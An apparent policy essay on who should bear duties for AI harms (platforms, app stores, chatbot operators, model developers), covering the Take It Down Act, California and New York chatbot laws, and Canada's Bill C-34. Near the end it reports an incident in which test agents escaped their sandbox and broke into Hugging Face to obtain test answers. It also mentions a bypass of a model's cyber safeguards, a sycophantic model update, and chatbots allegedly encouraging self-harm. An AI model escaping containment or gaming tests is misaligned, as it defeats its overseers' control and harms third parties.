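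Detection is easier for an app store than for a large network. A large network lacks context, so it has to rely on complaints. A store already reviews apps before listing them, and a reviewer can often recognise an undressing app from its own advertising. The store loses this advantage with a general chatbot, because the reviewer would have to guess what millions of users will ask for.

So Kraakman's model fits a social network well for removing the copies it hosts, but poorly for preventing the abuse in general. An app store can effectively block single-purpose apps that depend on it. These are reasons to give each a narrow duty rather than hold either responsible for the whole harm.

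Laidlaw raises a different objection, that Kraakman's model considers users only as possible wrongdoers. On the internet they also have rights to speak and to receive information, and a private company that decides what they may post is not bound by the norms that apply to public bodies. There is still a case for regulating platforms, but a good rule needs some protection for people whose lawful posts are removed. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, is more optimistic and credits gatekeepers with letting American lawmakers curb the worst online harms while regulating lightly.

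### The Take It Down Act

The main American test of this approach is a 2025 federal law that grew out of two school cases. In October 2023 Berry and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old victim in the Westfield case in New Jersey, each learned that classmates had made fake nudes of them. Chow (2025) reports in *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* that Berry's mother contacted Senator Ted Cruz's office, which then drafted the bill. Both girls testified at the Dallas hearing and lobbied Congress. The law is a very clear example of incident-driven legislation, because lawmakers wrote it in response to these cases and cited them throughout.

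The bill was still slow to pass. An attempt to attach it to a spending deal failed in December 2024, when Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged lawmakers to reject the whole deal. The bill passed the Senate unanimously in February 2025 and the House by 409 votes to 2 in April, with Melania Trump campaigning for it. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told Chow that technology companies accepted it partly because it left Section 230 unchanged and relied on the FTC for enforcement instead.

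The two main parts of the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) bind different people. The criminal part applies to anyone who knowingly publishes intimate images, real or fake, without consent. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. This part took effect at once. The other part requires "covered platforms" to remove such images. These are public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Broadband providers and email are exempt. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the duty began on 19 May 2026, two years and seven months after the incidents. It did not yet apply to any platform when Grok's images spread on X in January 2026.

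The victim, or someone authorised to act for her, sends the platform a signed written request with enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and contact details. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A cropped or newly generated version is not identical, so the victim may have to send another request.

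#### Removal after the fact

The most obvious objection is that all of this happens after somebody has made and shared the picture. Berry told the hearing that taking the images off Snapchat "doesn't wipe the photos off people's devices" and that someone could easily re-create them. The faster a picture spreads, the more of the harm comes before the deadline, and a picture can spread through a school in an afternoon.

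Late removal doesn't prevent the initial harm, but it still helps victims. Hollie Toups, another witness, described checking the internet every day for months in case her photographs had reappeared. For victims like her, a large part of the injury is continued availability, which the platform can limit but the toolmaker and the model developer cannot. Removal within 48 hours is a great improvement on Snapchat's eight and a half months.

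#### Short deadlines and false complaints

Critics worry more that platforms will also delete lawful posts. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". According to Chow, 12 organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), warned the Senate that it could suppress lawful speech. CDT had already argued in *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) that the threat of liability makes intermediaries less willing to host what their users post.

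The text of the Act gives them good grounds. A platform that leaves up an image it should have removed risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. But if it removes a lawful image in good faith because the violation seemed apparent, the Act protects it from claims over the removal. A moderator who has two days to act on a doubtful request is therefore safer deleting the image.

The Act also does little to deter false complaints. The person complaining must sign a statement, but the Act sets no penalty for a false one and gives the person who posted the image no way to contest the removal. American copyright law, which also relies on notice and takedown, has a counter-notice procedure and liability for knowing misrepresentation. Congress could have copied these without extending the 48-hour deadline, because a user can appeal after the image has come down.

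The Act gives platforms some protection for honest mistakes, since it penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply". The critics wrote before the removal duty began, so they based their prediction of wrongful removals on incentives rather than observed cases. The prediction is plausible, but the scale of the problem is unknown.

#### Who can enforce the duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not give victims a private right of action, meaning a right to sue, although some accounts say it does. Only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, by treating a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice. A victim can receive restitution from the person who published the image if a court convicts that person. The confusion may come from a separate 2022 law. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that this law lets victims sue the person who disclosed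 an image, but that it is unsettled whether the law covers deepfakes.

The Congressional Research Service also finds a gap in the removal duty. A court could conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes, because the criminal part of the Act names "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The better reading is that platforms must remove them, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. A platform facing FTC enforcement might also invoke Section 230, since Congress did not specify how the two laws interact.

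The FTC opened a complaint website on the day the duty began. It says that within days it had also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudification tools. It told them that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for requesting removal, though its template added that this was not a formal finding. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. These steps are a modest start, and Democrats had cautioned before the bill passed that a weakened FTC might not keep up.

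The letters to the nudification companies also show a limit of platform rules. The FTC faulted these companies for lacking a complaints process, not for selling tools that digitally undress people, so a company could answer the letter by adding a form to its website and keep selling the tool. Such sites also appear to be far more numerous than the major platforms. Andrea Powell, an advocate for victims, told the Dallas hearing that 9,000 websites exist specifically for deepfake abuse.

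### The fake Biden robocalls

The response to a fake call in 2024 suggests that telephone carriers suit the gatekeeper role better than social networks do. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded message that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a well-known local Democrat. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for a rival candidate, admitted commissioning the message. The candidate's campaign denied knowing about it.

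Investigators traced the calls to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put them on the network. On 6 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter. Two days later the FCC published a ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already restricted calls that used artificial or prerecorded voices without the recipient's consent.

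The ruling binds callers. It came 18 days after the fake Biden message, but the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, so the incident probably affected the ruling's timing more than its content. The 1991 law already applied to the Biden message because it was a recording, and the law covered prerecorded voices whether or not AI had made them.

The penalties were based on the false caller ID. Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million and follow a compliance plan. American carriers attach a digital attestation to calls, and Lingo had given these calls the highest level, certifying without a proper check that its customer had the right to use the number shown. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in June 2025.

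Lingo needed only to know its customer and check a telephone number, which is inexpensive. It could do both without listening to the message or judging its content, such as whether it was satire. The carrier could also act before anyone received the call, so the objection that platforms act too late is weaker here. But these checks work only for harms that depend on a false number. The same recording posted on a social network would not have faced them, and none of the FCC's measures put a duty on the company whose software cloned the voice.

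### India's rules on synthetic content

India has gone furthest in shortening deadlines. Its amended platform rules, issued on 10 February 2026 and in force since 20 February, require platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or government notice, down from 36 hours. Platforms must remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within two hours of a complaint from the person shown, down from 24 hours.

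The rules also require prominent labels on realistic synthetic audio and video, plus embedded metadata to help trace the material's origin. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. The labelling duty also applies to services that offer tools for making such content, so it covers part of the product layer. It works best on companies that want to comply, since someone making a fake nude has a strong incentive to use a tool that adds no label.

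Three hours leaves little time to question an order, especially for a small platform with no staff at night. A platform that ignores the rules also risks losing its safe harbour, which is a more serious threat than a fine for one image. The three-hour deadline is harder for a malicious private complainant to abuse than the American procedure, because only a court or the government can trigger it, but that restriction doesn't help if the government itself asks for too much.

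The labelling duty predates the Grok scandal, although the final rules arrived weeks after India's notice to X. The ministry had included the duty in a draft published in October 2025, citing viral deepfakes in general as the reason. Indian officials had been pressing platforms about deepfakes since at least November 2023, when a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread widely. The shorter deadlines are more plausibly a response to Grok, because they were missing from the October draft and appeared in the final text after the scandal. However, the rules name no incident, so the timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one.

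### App stores and other points of control

In dealing with app stores, regulators have relied mainly on requests. In June 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, reported the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content. She said the app sent German users' personal data to China without the protection that EU law requires. DeepSeek had not complied with her request in May to meet the legal requirements, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German stores.

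DeepSeek had no office in the EU, while Apple and Google both did. The argument for binding gatekeepers is most persuasive in cases like this, where the wrongdoer is known but difficult to compel. Kamp's report was a notice under the Digital Services Act, not an order, so the stores were left to review the complaint and decide. It applied existing privacy law, rather than a new rule made after an AI failure, to one product.

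Removing the app would also have had a limited effect, because users could still have reached DeepSeek through its website, and other companies could run its open-weight models on their own servers. Using those servers might even have been an improvement for Kamp's purpose, since the data need not go to China, but running a nudification model this way would defeat a rule against nudification.

A proposal published in *IEEE Spectrum*, an international engineering association's magazine, would regulate cloud services and payment systems, as well as app stores, as points of control. The attraction is that a commercial nudification service needs customers, computing power and a way to get paid. A website that avoids Apple's store may still need to accept cards. In earlier legal scholarship, Mann's *The promise of Internet intermediary liability* considered payment firms, internet providers and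 auction sites as gatekeepers.

Where a business depends on subscriptions, payment companies satisfy Kraakman's reliability condition better than app stores do, but they have no control over free tools. A card company sees the merchant and the amount but not the content, so its easiest response to legal risk is to drop a whole category of business. In July 2025 the online game shop itch.io hid its adult games from search, including ones that broke no law, after pressure from payment companies. A duty limited to specific merchants that a regulator or court has already identified would avoid much of this.

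App stores could bear a similar duty, but legislators would have to name them. Martin (2021), in *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*, describes how Amazon arranged its business so that it fell outside the legal definitions of "seller" and "distributor" and routinely escaped strict liability for defective goods. The Take It Down Act has a similar gap because it covers forums for user-generated content. An app store probably doesn't count as one, even when it sells an app built to undress people in images, because it mainly offers software that its operator has reviewed and approved.

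## The case for binding the company that offers the product

The company that offers a chatbot can change how it answers a distressed teenager. An app store can remove the chatbot from sale but cannot change its answers. The company decides who may open an account, writes the instructions that give the chatbot its character, and chooses whether it remembers earlier conversations. The company can also monitor a conversation as it happens, so it has a chance to act before anyone is hurt.

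Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, gives a general version of this argument in *Responsibility follows control*. He would put each duty on whoever controls the relevant choice. Product builders control which data and tools a system can reach and which of its actions need human approval. He notes that in many American states a bar can be liable if its staff serve a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm, even though the bar didn't make the drink.

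Existing law sometimes already holds the company that offers the product responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer. The result did not depend on who had built the chatbot.

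### The deaths that lawmakers cited

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders but did not run the app. Character.AI and Google settled several such lawsuits in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had contributed to a death.

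Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help.

Causation is hard to prove in such cases because a person who confides in a chatbot may have been in crisis long before. That weakens a claim for damages more than it weakens the case for regulation, since a safety protocol is meant to help people already in crisis.

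The California and New York measures count as incident-driven because lawmakers tied them to specific cases. California named its 2026 statute after Adam Raine. In New York, the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, cited Raine's death before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. A New York State Senate release, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, mentioned the Character.AI settlements in explaining the same bill.

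### California's two chatbot laws

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia filed her lawsuit, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. It has applied since 1 January 2026. An operator must disclose that its companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also keep a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

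SB 243 also required operators to tell minors that they were talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and adopt measures against sexually explicit content. But these requirements applied only if the operator knew that the user was a minor, so a company that never asked about age had fewer obligations.

Padilla's second bill, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, removes that advantage. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives operators a choice between determining each user's age and treating every user as a child.

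*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how the age check should work. For a chatbot in an app, the phone's operating system or the app store passes on one of four age brackets, based on information it collected when the user set up the account. A chatbot in a web browser may get no such signal. Its operator will then have to meet a stricter standard. Draft rules from the state's attorney general would accept facial age estimation, government identification or a cryptographic proof, but not the user's own statement of their age. The company that offers the chatbot therefore relies partly on Apple and Google to meet its duty.

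An operator that excludes children has little else to do beyond publishing a description of its age checks. One that admits them has a long list of duties:

- **Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children, including physical and severe psychological harm. It must explain its methods and take reasonable steps against the risks it finds.
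- **Default settings.** The chatbot may not build up a lasting memory of a child's conversations or send push notifications. A child gets at most one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.
- **Behaviour.** The operator must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, and discouraging a child from sharing safety concerns with a suitable adult.
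- **Crisis response.** If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.
- **Independent audit.** An outside auditor must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. The public sees only a high-level summary.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032, seven years after Adam Raine's death. This may exempt the makers of many specialised companion apps until then, although their other duties still apply.

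Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over, for example, a missing crisis protocol or a prohibited behaviour, but not over a missing audit or risk assessment. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records matter because the conversation is often a family's main evidence.

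The timetable appears to contain a mistake. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special protections for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't start until 1 July. California seems to have neither set in force for those six months. The suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, remains in force throughout.

### New York's twelve prohibited features

New York chose to ban features instead of requiring assessments and audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, about nine weeks before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), an operator may not offer minors a chatbot that:

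1. suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions;
2. implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
3. presents output as its personal opinion or makes emotional appeals;
4. flatters the user;
5. raises the user's emotions without being asked;
6. uses health or other personal information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier;
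7. deceives minors about its mechanical nature;
8. simulates companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation;
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults;
11. puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails;
12. produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

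Under the Act, the operator may offer these features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. The operator must give the restricted version to anyone whose age remains unknown. The Act therefore avoids the loophole in SB 243, even though it defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be a minor.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with the profits. The attorney general can also seek the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company that trains its own model on users' conversations, losing the algorithm could cost far more than the fine. Unlike California, New York gives families no right to sue under the new law.

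The bans on sexual material and on promoting self-harm are fairly clear, but others are not. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness in conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot tutor that tells a pupil "great work" might count as flattering her.

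The sixth ban could make a chatbot less safe. If a boy mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, it seems unlawful for the chatbot to use that information on Tuesday, even to recognise that he is getting worse. California's definition of persistent memory avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety. New York's text has no such exception, though the attorney general may be able to reduce the effect through regulations.

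### Whether the duty falls on the app or the model

Press reports often describe these laws as binding "developers". Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, writes that a violation could expose a chatbot developer to a lawsuit, and LaCasse uses the same word. The word is accurate only if it means the maker of an app rather than the company that trained the underlying model.

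California defines an operator as a person who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". A start-up that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model fits that definition, even though OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, but on the most natural reading it is not the operator of the start-up's app, because it supplies the model to the start-up and not to the app's users.

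New York's wording is different but has the same effect. The ban protects "covered users", a term that excludes anyone acting as an operator. A start-up that buys access to a model to run a chatbot is an operator, so selling it that access does not breach the ban. However, the definition of an operator includes affiliates and owners, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the law by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary.

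| Measure | Party bound | Covers an app built on another firm's model? | Covers a firm that only supplies the model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | Yes | Probably not | In force |
| California SB 1119 | Same, with most duties only if children are admitted | Yes | Probably not | Enacted; most duties start 1 July 2027 |
| New York S9051B | Operator, including affiliates and owners | Yes | Probably not, unless affiliated | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 |
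| Canada Bill C-34 | Operator of a large or specially designated chatbot service | Yes | Probably not | Bill in committee |

Rules written for companion chatbots may also miss general assistants. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support, friendship or romance. Under that description, Adam's Law might not cover ChatGPT, the product in the case that gave the law its name.

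But the statute is broader, covering a chatbot *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions, however the company markets it. Eichen and Leong conclude that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. An operator could still argue that its assistant does not meet social needs, and no court has settled the point.

That argument is harder to make under New York's definition, because it covers any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover homework tools and coding and shopping assistants. The final text exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. This limit is sensible, since a child can confide in any chatbot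 that will talk about anything.

### Eight states sue OpenAI under existing law

On 14 October 2026, without waiting for these statutes, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them.

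These lawsuits enforce existing law and create no duty for other companies. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces the strategy to New Mexico's case against Meta, in which the state argued that the company had called its platforms safe for children while knowing they were not. The jury and judge ordered Meta to pay a total of $942 million. This theory fits the company that offers the product, because it makes the promises to consumers. A developer that supplies only other businesses makes fewer such promises.

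OpenAI is both operator and developer, and the states want remedies that affect both roles. Besides penalties and changes to ChatGPT, they have asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That request has little to do with what OpenAI told parents, and a court could grant the consumer claims with much narrower remedies.

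Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks. California's lawsuit of 16 November instead concerns alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models and agents.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn police

After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in 2026, Canada faced the question of when a chatbot company must tell the police what a user has written. The newsletter AI Governance Lead (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", and that safety staff had recommended notifying Canadian authorities. OpenAI did not contact police before the attack.

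This is perhaps the best example of a duty that only the operator can perform, because the operator holds both the account details and the conversation. A developer that only supplies the model might see the text but would not know who wrote it.

As of early December 2026, Canada had not enacted a duty to warn. Federal officials met OpenAI after the shooting, and the company later told them it was strengthening its criteria for contacting police, a voluntary step (arcanistzed, *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*). In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, and British Columbia sued OpenAI. The province's attorney general also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney then promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but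 it was unclear whether he meant a new bill or the existing one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026) in the House of Commons on 10 June. Unlike the previous online harms bill, it has a separate set of duties for chatbots, and arcanistzed believes that the shooting had a major influence on it. As introduced, section 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people when the user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt somebody.

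The bill is much weaker on warning the police. Section 17 directs a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. On that wording alone, an operator that ignored the guidelines would not break the law.

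False reports and the loss of privacy are good reasons to hesitate before making the duty binding. Suppose ten million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches all ten but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would report about 1,000 innocent people. Human reviewers could reduce that number, but only by reading private conversations. According to an Epoch Times article on the bill's chatbot provisions, unclear duties with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to police.

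A narrow duty would avoid the worst of this. Parliament could require a report only when a human reviewer finds a credible and imminent threat, much as California does for notifying parents about self-harm. But an account flagged months before an attack might not meet that test, so such a duty might not have led to a warning about Tumbler Ridge.

The bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee on 1 December. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), by a law professor who testified that day, counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to the cabinet or to the Commission, which does not exist yet.

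### What age checks cost

Most of the American protections depend on knowing which users are children, which requires checking adults' ages too. Geist described the drawbacks of age checks when he opposed the part of Bill C-34 that would keep under-16s off social media. Identity documents can leak, and face scans cannot reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. Scans are also less accurate for some racialised groups. Early evidence from Australia's social media ban and Britain's age checks suggests that many children get around them.

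Chatbot users face the same methods, and they may have more to lose because their conversations can be more intimate than public posts. Someone who wants to ask about an illness or an abusive partner has reason not to show a passport first. New York requires companies to delete age data after the check and to offer at least one method that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. California's age signal is even less intrusive because it reveals only an age bracket, but it is only as reliable as the age someone entered when setting up the phone.

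California's operators can avoid age checks by giving everyone the child version, but few are likely to, since adults would then also face the two-hour daily limit. Some companies will probably exclude minors instead, because that is much cheaper than meeting all the duties towards them. Excluding minors would protect some teenagers from harm, but others would lose a useful tool. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

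### Operators that did not build the model

The most serious difficulty with regulating operators, which Brown raised, is that many of them cannot repair a model they did not build. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) add in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that often only the developer knows about a model's faults, so placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it does not know about or control.

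Excessive agreeableness is a good example. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because the model had become too eager to please. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by the newsletter theinnovationattorney, reports that OpenAI traced the fault to a training reward based on users' approval. OpenAI could correct the fault because it controlled the training. A small company using a model with such a fault could change the model's instructions, filter its replies or switch to another supplier, but could not change the reward.

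The California State Assembly's *SB 1119* records a related complaint about Adam's Law from a business group, the American Innovators Network, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The delayed audits partly address this concern, but a start-up still needs a risk assessment before each substantial modification. A new version of its supplier's model could count as such a modification if it materially changes how the chatbot performs, even though the start-up did not design the change.

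Still, a small operator can do a lot without changing the model. It can turn off memory, limit session length, show a crisis number and refuse to market a romantic character to children. These are the cheapest precautions available, and the developer of a general-purpose model is not well placed to choose them for every app. A company that cannot afford these precautions can decide not to offer an intimate chatbot to minors.

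The duties about what the chatbot says are harder to meet. An operator can test for flattery or encouragement of self-harm, but to test well it needs information about the model's known faults. Neither California's nor New York's new law requires the developer to share that information. A start-up can ask for it in its contract but has little bargaining power against a supplier the size of OpenAI or Google. A developer also has less reason to fix the faults itself when its customers carry the legal duty.

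## The case for binding model developers

Thousands of apps may rely on one model, and when its developer retrains it to correct a problem, every product running on the developer's servers gets the fix. The developer also decides when to release a model and can delay the release until it finishes testing the model.

Developers test new models, and often use them for their own work, before customers can buy access. Some failures happen at this stage, when no operator, platform or app store is involved, so a rule that binds only those companies cannot address them. This concern was largely theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems.

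### Regulating the company or the model

A law on developers must define which developers it covers. Many American measures start from the computation used in training and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which only the largest training runs exceed. Computation is fairly easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to what a model can do because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computation.

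In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the large companies that build the most advanced models, known as frontier models, rather than each model or use. Coverage would depend on a measure such as a company's total spending on AI research and development, so a new training technique would not exempt a large developer, and the rules would not accidentally cover a start-up with one unusual model.

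Their other reason is that many of the risks come from how a company behaves in general, rather than from any one model. A developer has to protect its models from theft, decide which staff may use an unreleased system, and respond when an employee raises a concern. But a company that builds something dangerous cheaply would stay under the limit, as it would have under California's failed threshold for fine-tuning.

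In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that a developer can make a model safe at all. They argue that whether an output does harm depends on the circumstances of its use, which is information the model usually lacks. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into giving up a password. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, and the text may be harmless until somebody adds a malicious link. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the email provider's filters.

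Narayanan and Kapoor make a good argument against making developers answer for everything people do with their models. It also applies to hacking ability, since a model that finds weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders. But before release, the developer also controls the circumstances, including who has access, which safeguards are on and how well the test environment is sealed. Their argument is therefore weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which concerns company conduct, than against a law that requires each model to be safe in itself.

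### Claude Mythos and the voluntary review

Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls its cyber capabilities unprecedented and says a remarkable shift in American AI policy began with the announcement. For months before, Trump administration officials had dismissed national security concerns about AI and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to override state safety laws. Bullock also says Mythos led Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, to back a federal bill.

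The trigger was an announcement of what a model could do. The announcement was not an incident by the AI Incident Database's definition, which requires harm or a near miss, but it had the publicity that lawmakers respond to.

The administration responded with an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June. According to TensorFeed, the White House had withdrawn an earlier version on 28 May, hours before the planned signing, after calls from the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The signed order lets developers submit frontier models for up to 30 days of federal review before release, with a focus on cybersecurity and national security. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies it as Executive Order 14409 and notes that it explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release.

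The order therefore created no duty for any developer. A company can decline the review and release its model the same day. The review could still be useful, because a month's notice of a model's hacking ability gives banks, hospitals and software firms time to fix weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend testing for a similar reason, to give defenders early warning.

#### The export controls on Anthropic

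The same government showed in June that it could also compel a developer, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government did so because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security weaknesses and show how to exploit them.

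The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access to the models.

This was a binding measure, but it applied existing export law to one company and set no standard for others. It shows how much leverage a government has over a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, since one instruction stopped all use of the model. Acting at the developer level also cut off American customers whom the controls did not cover, including those using the model for harmless work. A narrower rule about who may use the riskiest functions would have done less unintended harm, though Anthropic would have needed a way to check its users.

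### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) call the breach the first known case of an autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

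OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. For the test, researchers had turned off the safety filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents escaped the isolated environment OpenAI had confined them to and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Apparently, nobody had told them to do so.

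No rule for operators or platforms could have prevented this incident, because there was no app or customer and Hugging Face had no part in the test. A government review before release would have come too late, because the incident involved a model that had not yet been released.

The incident doesn't settle whether the law should focus on models or companies. The models did something their developer neither wanted nor expected, which is a reason to worry about models. But a better-sealed environment might have contained them, so the break-in was also a failure of OpenAI's testing practice. Arnold and Llerena point out that the public doesn't know how hard the environment was to escape, how strongly the instructions pushed the agents to succeed, or how long OpenAI took to notice. These details matter because a weak test environment would call for a different rule than a model that can escape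 a strong one.

### Why the law may not have required a report

OpenAI described the incident voluntarily. Three states have laws that require developers to report a "critical safety incident": SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Arnold and Llerena write that all three define the term identically, and that it arguably does not cover the break-in. The definition has four categories:

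1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
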